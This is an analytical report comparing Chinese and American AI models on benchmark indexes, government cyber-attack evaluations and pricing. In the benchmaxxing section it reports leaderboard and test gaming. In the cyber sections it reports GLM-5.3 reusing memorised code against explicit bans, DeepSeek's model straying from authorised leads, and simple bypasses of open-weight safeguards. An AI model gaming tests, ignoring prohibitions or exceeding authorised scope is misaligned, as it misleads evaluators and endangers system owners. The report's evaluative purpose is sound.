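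Scaling01 estimated K3's lag on two indexes by finding the American models that scored just above and just below it. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5 (90% range 153.9 to 158.2), which scaling01 calculated from the few results then available.

Scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems, which K3 does well, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index includes more mathematics. On FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard math problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

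These figures all measure how long ago an American model was at K3's level. scaling01 also estimated how long China would take to reach the best American level at the time. If the Chinese trend continued, a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The difference between the two measures helps explain how "weeks behind" and "most of a year behind" could both describe July 2026.

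K3 also arrived when several companies were catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six laboratories with a model above 50 on the index, up from two in early June. Two of the four newcomers, SpaceXAI and Meta, are American, so what looked like China catching up with America was partly a broader trend that included American companies.

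### Why K3 lost its third place

K3 kept third place for about a week. On July 24 Artificial Analysis scored the new Claude Opus 5 at 61, which put K3 fourth, and K3 dropped further as more American models came out. Over the same period Artificial Analysis also changed the index.

The index is a weighted average of about ten benchmarks, and the firm replaces tests that no longer separate the best models. Version 4.1, in June, gave more weight to agent tasks. In version 4.2, on September 4, Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a science test that the leading models had mastered, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40% "to prevent gaming". Version 4.3 introduced a harder set of command-line tasks for agents and raised the private share to 45%.

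These changes affected scores substantially. Opus 5 scored 61 in July and 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis upgraded the models that grade the answers. It scored 51 on version 4.3, although it had not become worse.

To see what the method alone did to the gap, we can compare the same two models on two versions of the index.

| American model | Chinese model | Earlier version | Later version | Gap before | Gap after |
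|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.0: 60 and 54 | 4.1: 55 and 43 | 6 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 | 4.1: 59 and 57 | 4.3: 47 and 44 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 4.1: 60 and 57 | 4.3: 50 and 44 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | 4.1: 61 and 57 | 4.3: 51 and 44 | 4 | 7 |

The first row uses results that Artificial Analysis published in April and revised in June. The gap between GPT-5.5 and K2.6 doubled without either company releasing anything. The gap also widened in the other three rows.

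K3's fall can be divided in the same way. On July 17 it was 3 points behind the leader, Fable 5. On version 4.3 it was 9 points behind the new leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which both scored 53. Fable 5's lead over K3 grew from 3 points to 6, so the new method accounts for 3 of the 6 points by which the gap to the leader widened. The other 3 come from the two newer models scoring higher than Fable 5. The scores are rounded, so each share could be off by a point.

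K3 fell in rank mainly because newer models overtook it. Artificial Analysis named six models ahead of K3 on version 4.3. Fable 5 and Sol had already been ahead in July, and the other four, all American, came out after K3. The new method may have moved K3 down one more place. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was 3 points behind K3 in July, but by September SpaceXAI ranked above Moonshot. I can't rule out that SpaceXAI had released a better model in between.

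The gaps are more likely to have widened because the tests got harder than because private tests exposed models that had trained on public ones. Easy tests give every strong model a similar score, so replacing them with harder ones spreads the models out. Training on public tests is not a good explanation for K3, which did well on the two private tests added in versions 4.2 and 4.3. In July it had come second on AA-Briefcase and led all models on AutomationBench-AA.

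### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the new index

Moonshot responded on October 23 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes as K3 with further post-training. It scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index. The original K3 scored 44 on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*, so the 11-point gain came from changes to the model, not to the scoring method.

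Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored higher, and that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier on this index. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists the model fourth rather than second. The firm ranks a model separately at different effort settings, which control how long it reasons, so Opus 5.5 probably took all three places above Kimi K3.1 Pro.

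The leading American score on the index was therefore 63 in August, 53 on version 4.3 and 58 in October. Plotting those numbers would make it look as if American AI got worse in the autumn. The Chinese lag went from 3 points in July to 9 and back to 3. Much of that movement depends on who released a model last.

By October 28 Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of its index, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place. According to Artificial Analysis, version 5.0.1 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability). Several of the tests are new, including one on changing open-source software and one on doing scientific work at a command line. K3.1 Pro's score of 55 can't be compared with any score on the new version, so the figure behind the October headlines was out of date within a week. On November 17 OpenAI's GPT-6.2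 Astra entered the new index in second place.

Franzen also reported allegations of a paid-influencer scandal around the K3.1 Pro launch. Even if they are false, social media praise during launch week is poor evidence of a model's quality.

### Training toward benchmarks

"Benchmaxxing" is researchers' term for a laboratory concentrating on test sets so heavily that a model's scores no longer match its performance in real use. *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, defines it roughly this way. The term covers at least three practices, which distort scores in different ways.

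**Contamination** occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, sometimes by accident because the questions are on the public internet. The model can then reproduce an answer without being able to work it out. Private questions are the best protection.

**Practice on similar tasks.** Many companies buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on, according to Interconnects, which describes subtle benchmaxxing as "the industry standard across a remarkable number of labs". The model does get better at that kind of task, so the score misleads only when people take it as a sign of general ability. Keeping the questions private offers less protection against this, because a laboratory can practice a type of task without seeing the actual questions.

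A laboratory can enter several unpublished versions of a model on a leaderboard and publish only the one that does best. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and luck moves each score by about 10 points either way. The best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average, which is more than a third of the 39-point gap in March. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that providers could distort Arena's rankings by swapping variants without public disclosure. They also showed that training on Arena-style data raises scores on tests derived from Arena, so a high rank may partly reflect adaptation to Arena.

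In the best-known recent accusation, critics said in 2025 that the American company Meta had used specialized variants of its Llama 4 model to improve its place on leaderboards and might have trained on test questions. Meta disputed this. Interconnects also notes that Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have "very mixed reputations" among users despite excellent scores.

Chinese laboratories may have somewhat stronger reasons to care about public scores. Interconnects argues that Z.ai's place on indexes such as Artificial Analysis' directly affects its share price and helps it raise money and keep up morale. scaling01 found that since about autumn 2025 the leading Chinese laboratories had improved faster on the Artificial Analysis index than American ones, despite having less computing power. One explanation is that the tests are public and easy to train toward. But scaling01 also suggests that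 catching up is easier than leading, that the two Chinese companies with the fastest progress may just have been lucky, and that distillation may have helped.

Release schedules also make Chinese models look better in comparisons. Interconnects estimates that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Z.ai can keep improving its scores while its American rivals test for safety. A newly released Chinese model is therefore compared with American models that were finished several months earlier.

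Outsiders can suspect the problem when a model does much better on public tests than on private ones, as Ihle found for Chinese models in general. Another sign is that a model excels on the tests its maker chose but does poorly on related ones. K3's weakness on FrontierMath looks like this second sign, though it may only show that Moonshot gave mathematics less attention than coding.

The private tests are the best evidence in K3's favor. On AA-Briefcase, where models complete long office projects from thousands of files, Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 1,543, Fable 5 at 1,574 and Sol at 1,501. Moonshot had never seen the questions, so K3 could not have memorized the answers in training. However, K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

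Interconnects reached a similar view of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's August model. It called the model's scores "the real deal" but said the model was probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol. GLM-5.3 could not process images. A company with fewer kinds of customers can concentrate its post-training on coding agents, a valuable use that benchmarks cover well.

### Reading the next "China has caught up" headline

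1. Find the score behind the headline and who produced it. If it came from the developer, read the footnotes for different harnesses, altered tasks and fallbacks, and look for subjects that the table leaves out.
2. If the score is an Elo rating, ignore any percentage and use the difference in points. A lead of 35 points means that people prefer the leader about 55% of the time, 100 points means 64%, and 200 points means 76%.
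3. If the score comes from an index, write down the version and compare only scores from that version. When the version has changed, look for two older models that appear in both and see how far the gap between them moved.
4. Look for a result on private questions, and for one on a subject where the new model's maker published nothing. A model that has caught up in general should do well on both.
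5. Check when the American models in the comparison came out. K3 matched models that were one to seven weeks old, which is impressive, but a model that matches one from the previous winter is months behind even if the two scores are identical.
6. Look again after the next American releases. Opus 5 overtook K3 in eight days, and Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place within five days of K3.1 Pro's launch. A Chinese model that was still near the top two months later would be much stronger evidence.

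## Testing hacking ability, where a short lag matters for security

Governments watch AI hacking ability more closely than almost any other skill. A model that can find a flaw in software can help the software's owner repair it or help an intruder get in. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could reliably finish alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

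Open weights make growing hacking ability harder to manage. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy the model to private machines and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. The lag between closed and open models therefore gives defenders who have access to the best closed models months to find and repair flaws before attackers get an open model of similar ability.

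Defenders had a head start of about five months in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that open models with similar abilities "have now arrived", referring to Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

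### The British estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, UK AISI published its first estimate of the hacking lag, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and looked for earlier closed models that had done equally well.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

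The second part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind on this simulation. The upper end of the published range applies only to GLM-5.2.

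UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer network simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just can't keep track of a long task.

The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI measured this internally and did not publish the detailed results, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement comes from the choice of models.

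A lag of four to seven months is still large when the frontier moves this fast. If the length of tasks the best closed models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, they can handle tasks 2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 times as long as a model four months behind can, and 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8 times as long as one seven months behind can.

The open models were cheaper, though. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker who can afford dozens of attempts may not need a reliable model, but a low price doesn't help with steps that V4 Pro can't do at all.

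In July, CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. It judged the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, compared with six months for its general ability. It found a much larger gap to the newest models. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

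GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how users phrased their requests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose.

### Kimi K3 and the newest American models

The two governments' institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, while the weights were still private.

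K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The best American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The benchmark covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for partial progress, which earned K3 all of its points. A full exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 produced none, while the best American models produced them for an average of 20 flaws.

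On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven of ten. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, but it does show that an open-weight model can sometimes finish the attack without help.

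The simulation is easier to attack than a real company's network in some respects. Nobody defends it, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the simulation's designers made sure that a route to the target exists. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

The institutes did not convert K3's result into a lag in months, but CAISI's earlier report gives a rough minimum. GPT-5.5, which is nearly three months older than K3, had scored 41% on ExploitBench, and K3 did not match it. The American average of 76% was also far above the 57% that CAISI had recorded for Mythos Preview two weeks before. Newer American models probably account for most of that difference, since GLM-5.2's score changed by only three points between the two reports.

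The institutes compared K3 with American models whose outer safeguards they had switched off, as in CAISI's July report. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which leaves a wide margin of error. Still, K3 was about level with the best American models on some general indexes that month and clearly behind them at hacking, so a general index is a poor guide to hacking ability.

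### GLM-5.3: Z.ai's scores and outside tests

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and highlighted its hacking ability. The company trained the model on security tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

The table lists Z.ai's scores, as reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, alongside later results from Anthropic and two security companies, Irregular and A Security. The later results come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* and Infosecurity Magazine.

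| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Find known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 83.6% |
| Z.ai | Develop exploits, with partial credit (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Anthropic | Develop complete exploits (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
| Irregular | Complete multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |
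| A Security | Find planted flaws in web applications | 86% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 86% |

Even by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matched the best American models at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. It led on CyberGym by less than one percentage point. Z.ai set no time limit on those tasks, according to its model card, whereas the government institutes capped the tokens each model could use.

Z.ai's ExploitBench score looks credible. It is close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview in July, and Anthropic also found that the two models performed similarly. In Anthropic's tests, one model succeeded 50 times and the other 56 times, in 410 attempts each. That gap of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than the variation expected by chance. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of open ones, so the agreement with Z.ai's own figure is useful.

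On September 17, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times. Four months before August was April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In July, UK AISI had warned that its study could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. GLM-5.3 largely did so, within about four months.

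Other measures put the gap at six months or more. Barry estimated six to seven months from Epoch AI's hacking index, and Irregular's scenarios suggest about eight. The first closed model to complete any of these scenarios was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that GLM-5.2 completed none, while GLM-5.3 completed three in tests Irregular published in October. Irregular attributed GLM-5.2's failures to weak execution over long chains of steps, since its technical skill on short tasks was similar to that of American models. UK AISI had also found a longer lag on its network simulation than on its short tasks.

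Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. The model repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when testers explicitly banned it from doing so. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory too, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is worse than its rivals. But scores on public code can overstate any model's ability to find new flaws, even when the model has no internet access.

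### A vendor's test that put Chinese models first

In November the Israeli company A Security reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 had matched or beaten five commercial American models. DeepSeek's model found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. A Security built the test applications itself, so no model could have trained on them, and the result is probably sound for the task it tested.

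The result is weaker evidence of how the two countries compare, partly because the rival models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The comparison left out Anthropic's models, which had been among the strongest in the government tests, and one of the rivals, GPT-5.6 Sol, was four months old.

The task also suited cheaper models, because A Security's system did much of the planning that a model must do for itself in a long network attack. A Security ran every model inside this system of four cooperating agents and gave each model the same 100 leads to follow. Most of the models also scored close together. Each test application contained 14 flaws, so a score of 93% means finding 13 and 86% means finding 12. DeepSeek's lead over GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash was therefore about one flaw per application.

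By contrast, the same DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, scored 0% at developing complete exploits in Anthropic's tests, as did Kimi K3, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese models are much closer to American ones at finding flaws in web applications than at building full browser exploits. Earlier tests fit this pattern. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

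By A Security's figures, DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the American models. GLM-5.3 cost $10.49, more than the cheapest American model. These figures leave out several parts of a full scan. DeepSeek's model strayed from its assigned lead most often, on at least 4.5% of leads, which would worry a company that had authorised tests on only some of its systems.

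### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model, while selected security partners tested it in controlled environments. The company also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. One expert quoted by Baptista and Chen of Reuters saw this as a sign that Chinese developers were managing the risks of open weights in a more sophisticated way. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

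Two weeks is short compared with a lag of four months or more, and the safeguards did not work well in later tests. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple methods, none of which worked against Anthropic's protected models. Irregular's testers encountered no refusals in any of the 13 attack scenarios. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after publication.

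The main outside tests also came too late to affect the release, because CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular all published their findings after Z.ai had made the weights public and could no longer withdraw them. The joint test of K3 came out only four days before Moonshot published that model's weights.

Z.ai argues that open models help defenders, and it offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including over 1,000 that it rates high or critical. In at least one documented case, an open model also helped defenders respond to a real attack. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests.

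Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can then stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They disagree mainly about how quickly ordinary organisations can repair their systems, which no model benchmark measures. Cost also limits attackers. Tom's Hardware notes that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. That price rules out most amateurs, but a state could afford the hardware and a criminal group could rent it.

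### Military use

Public evidence that China's armed forces use these models is thin, and most of it dates from 2025. That October, Reuters reported on a review of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records, which found that about a dozen tenders from People's Liberation Army (PLA) units that year mentioned DeepSeek and only one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a self-driving military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek.

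These records show interest more than use. A tender describes what a unit wants to buy, and the Xi'an figures come from the system's developers. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the wider defence industry, but Reuters could not verify that count.

A mention of DeepSeek also does not prove that the company helped, because anyone can download its weights. In 2024, for example, Chinese researchers with links to the PLA built a military chatbot on Meta's open-weight Llama.

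The evidence on military hacking is weaker still. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Axios, which reported the finding, named neither the attacker nor the models, and open-source agents can run on American models as easily as on Chinese ones.

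## Comparing prices per token and per finished task

Chinese models have a reputation for being cheap. Whether they deserve it depends on which of three prices one compares.

Developers list prices per token on their websites. These prices are useful for estimating the cost of a job of known size, such as translating an archive, and for tracking how one model's price has changed over time. They are a poor guide for choosing between models, because models split text into tokens differently and use different numbers of tokens on the same job.

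The cost per solved task is the measure for a customer choosing a model, since it accounts for both token use and failures. If each attempt costs c and a share s of attempts succeed, a user who keeps trying pays c/s on average for each success. A model that costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time therefore costs $0.50 per solved task, as does one that costs $0.40 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. But someone has to check which attempts failed. If each check costs $1, the cost per solved task rises to $3.00 for the model with $0.20 attempts and $1.75 for the one with $0.40 attempts.

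Whether a low price can last depends partly on what the service costs its provider. Companies rarely publish that cost, so outsiders have to infer it.

### List prices

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens for ordinary requests. Cached input is text the provider has already processed for the same customer, such as the earlier part of a conversation, and can reuse at a discount. The prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and an earlier OpenAI price list, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*, Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing*, and the price pages of Google Cloud, Google and Kimi. The GLM-5.3 prices come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

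| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 | undated |
| Qwen4-Max (Beijing) | about 1.47 | not listed | about 4.40 | undated |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 | August |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | 1.32 | 0.044 | 3.96 | September 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 | September 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | 0.22 | 0.007 | 0.66 | September 8 |
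| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 | November 21 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 | November 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | October 4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 | from December 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 | November 21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 0.075 | 3.75 | until December 31 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | September 27 |

Alibaba charges 10 yuan for input and 30 yuan for output. The dollar figures use 6.8 yuan to the dollar, the rate implied by DeepSeek's yuan and dollar prices.

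The most expensive models are American, and their output costs about ten times as much as GLM-5.3's. Below the top, American and Chinese prices overlap. Kimi K3 costs more than GPT-6.2 Sol for new input, cached input and output. GPT-6 Luna costs less than DeepSeek's small V4 Flash for new input and output, but more for cached input. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two most expensive models in the table, costs less than GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 for cached input.

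List prices give an incomplete picture of what customers pay. Google will double today's introductory price for Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027. Customers who can wait for an answer get 50% off at Anthropic and 40% off K3 at Moonshot, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*. Large customers also negotiate discounts. Many programmers pay for a monthly subscription instead, and Z.ai's seems to have become more expensive. Its coding plans ran from $12.60 to $112 a month when it launched GLM-5.2 and from $18 to $168 with GLM-5.3, while the price per token stayed the same. Some of that rise may be the end of a discount, since $12.60 is exactly 30% below $18.

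### How caching changes the bill

Caching matters most for agents. A model has no memory between requests, so at every step the agent's software sends the whole record of the job again, plus whatever is new. Suppose each step adds the same amount of text. After n steps the software has sent 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 blocks of text, of which only n were new. The share that the provider can serve from its cache is therefore

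h = 1 − 2/(n + 1)

That comes to 90% for a 19-step job and 98% for a 99-step job. Real agents do a little worse because caches expire, in some cases after five minutes, and software sometimes rewrites the record.

With I million input tokens and O million output tokens, the cost of a job is

C = I × [(1 − h) × new-input price + h × cached-input price] + O × output price

In its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI used prices of $1.74 per million tokens for new input, $0.0145 for cached input and $3.48 for output. The prices for its American rival, GPT-5.4 mini, were $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. V4 was more than twice as expensive for new input but cost about a fifth as much for cached input.

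For a job with 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens and no caching, V4 costs $1.91 (1.74 + 0.05 × 3.48) and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.98 (0.75 + 0.05 × 4.50), so V4 costs about twice as much. With 90% of the input cached, V4 costs $0.36 ($0.174 for uncached input, $0.013 for cached input and $0.174 for output) and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.37. With 98% cached, V4 costs $0.22 and GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.31, so V4 is about 30% cheaper. The two cost the same when about 89% of the input is cached.

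Neither company changed its prices between those three results. A firm that sends a model thousands of unrelated documents and a firm that runs long coding agents could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about which model is cheaper.

The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens, which real models don't. CAISI therefore ran both models on its benchmarks and added up each model's costs. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench, because its method can't yet handle that test's scoring, and ARC-AGI-2, because of technical trouble with GPT-5.4 mini's run.

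CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved. That keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out the cost of failed attempts, and the tasks that both can solve are probably the easier ones. These limitations should matter little for these two models, which solved similar shares of most tests, but they would matter much more in a comparison between V4 and a flagship.

### V4's price after April

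CAISI's prices were already out of date when it published its results on May 1. *DeepSeek slashes V4-Pro API pricing with major discount* (Gülen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek announced large reductions on April 25, the day after releasing V4. DeepSeek first presented the 75% discount on V4 Pro as a promotion, then made it permanent from the end of May, according to a notice quoted in CodeGrit's *A discount that stayed*. By June 3, DeepSeek listed V4 Pro at $0.435 for new input, $0.003625 for cached input and $0.87 for output, exactly a quarter of the prices CAISI had used.

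All three prices fell by the same proportion, so CAISI's results are easy to update. Before the cut, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini across the seven benchmarks. If GPT-5.4 mini's price stayed the same, V4 was 65% to 88% cheaper after the cut.

That lasted until August 16, when DeepSeek introduced new prices with separate rates for peak and off-peak hours. It had announced them on August 13 (DeepSeek, 2026). The table shows what the same job cost at each stage.

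| Prices used | No caching | 90% cached | 98% cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, April list price | $1.91 | $0.36 | $0.22 |
| V4 Pro, June | $0.48 | $0.09 | $0.06 |
| V4 Pro, from August 16, peak | $1.52 | $0.37 | $0.27 |
| V4 Pro, from August 16, off-peak | $0.76 | $0.18 | $0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, April | $0.98 | $0.37 | $0.31 |

The 1,100% increase in the headline of Caixin's *DeepSeek Launches V4-Pro and Raises API Prices by as Much as 1,100%* (2026) applies only to cached input, which went from 0.025 yuan to 0.3 yuan, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026). The job in the table became about three to five times as expensive at peak hours, depending on caching, and about twice as expensive off-peak. When 90% of the input is cached, V4 at peak hours again costs as much as GPT-5.4 mini did.

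Most foreign customers pay less than the headlines suggested. DeepSeek charges its peak rate from 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, Monday to Friday, which is about a fifth of the week. Those hours fall at night in the United States, so American companies working normal hours pay the off-peak rate. European companies pay the peak rate for much of the morning.

### Flagships and small models

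News reports usually compare a Chinese model with the best American one. When DeepSeek raised its prices, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) compared V4 Pro's new output price of $3.96 with $50 for Claude Fable 5, so V4 Pro costs about one-thirteenth as much. V4 Pro is 12% cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, which costs $4.50.

CAISI excluded every American model that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. That left only GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI had rated slightly below V4 overall. Because this rule excludes expensive American models, it is bound to produce a tougher rival for V4 than a flagship would be.

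It is still the better comparison for most purposes. A company with the only model able to do a job can charge a lot for it, but once several companies can do that job, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running the model. V4 was about eight months behind, and by April OpenAI was selling similar ability as a "mini" model at a small fraction of a flagship's price. A customer who moves from a flagship to V4 saves a lot of money, but most of the saving comes from accepting a less capable model. Moving to GPT-5.4 mini could have saved about as much.

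This argument doesn't apply to customers who need to keep data in-house. Anyone can download V4, but only OpenAI and its partners can run GPT-5.4 mini, the American small model, on their own machines.

The gap looks different again when the Chinese model is close to the frontier. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported Artificial Analysis's figures for the average cost per task on its Intelligence Index, with all models running at high or maximum reasoning effort.

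| Model | Country | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 63 | $2.34 |
| Grok 4.6 | US | 61 | $0.84 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 60 | $0.84 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 60 | $0.68 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 53 | $0.44 |

GLM-5.3 cost 71% less per task than Claude Opus 5 and scored three points lower. That is a real saving for many customers. But Grok 4.6, from SpaceXAI, cost 64% less than Opus 5 and scored one point higher than GLM-5.3. K3 cost the same as Grok. These averages don't seem to adjust for how many tasks each model solved, so they understate the cost per solved task, especially for the weaker models.

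Price per token can be a misleading guide to the cost of a task. Opus 5's output tokens cost 5.7 times as much as GLM-5.3's, but a task cost only 3.4 times as much. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same list prices, but GLM-5.3 cost 55% more per task, presumably because it reasons for longer.

GLM-5.2's discount was real, but part of it was the usual discount on an older level of ability. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, put its cost at as little as a quarter of Claude Opus 4.8's or GPT-5.5's for "similar agentic and coding capabilities". But CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was four months older than GPT-5.5.

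### American price cuts

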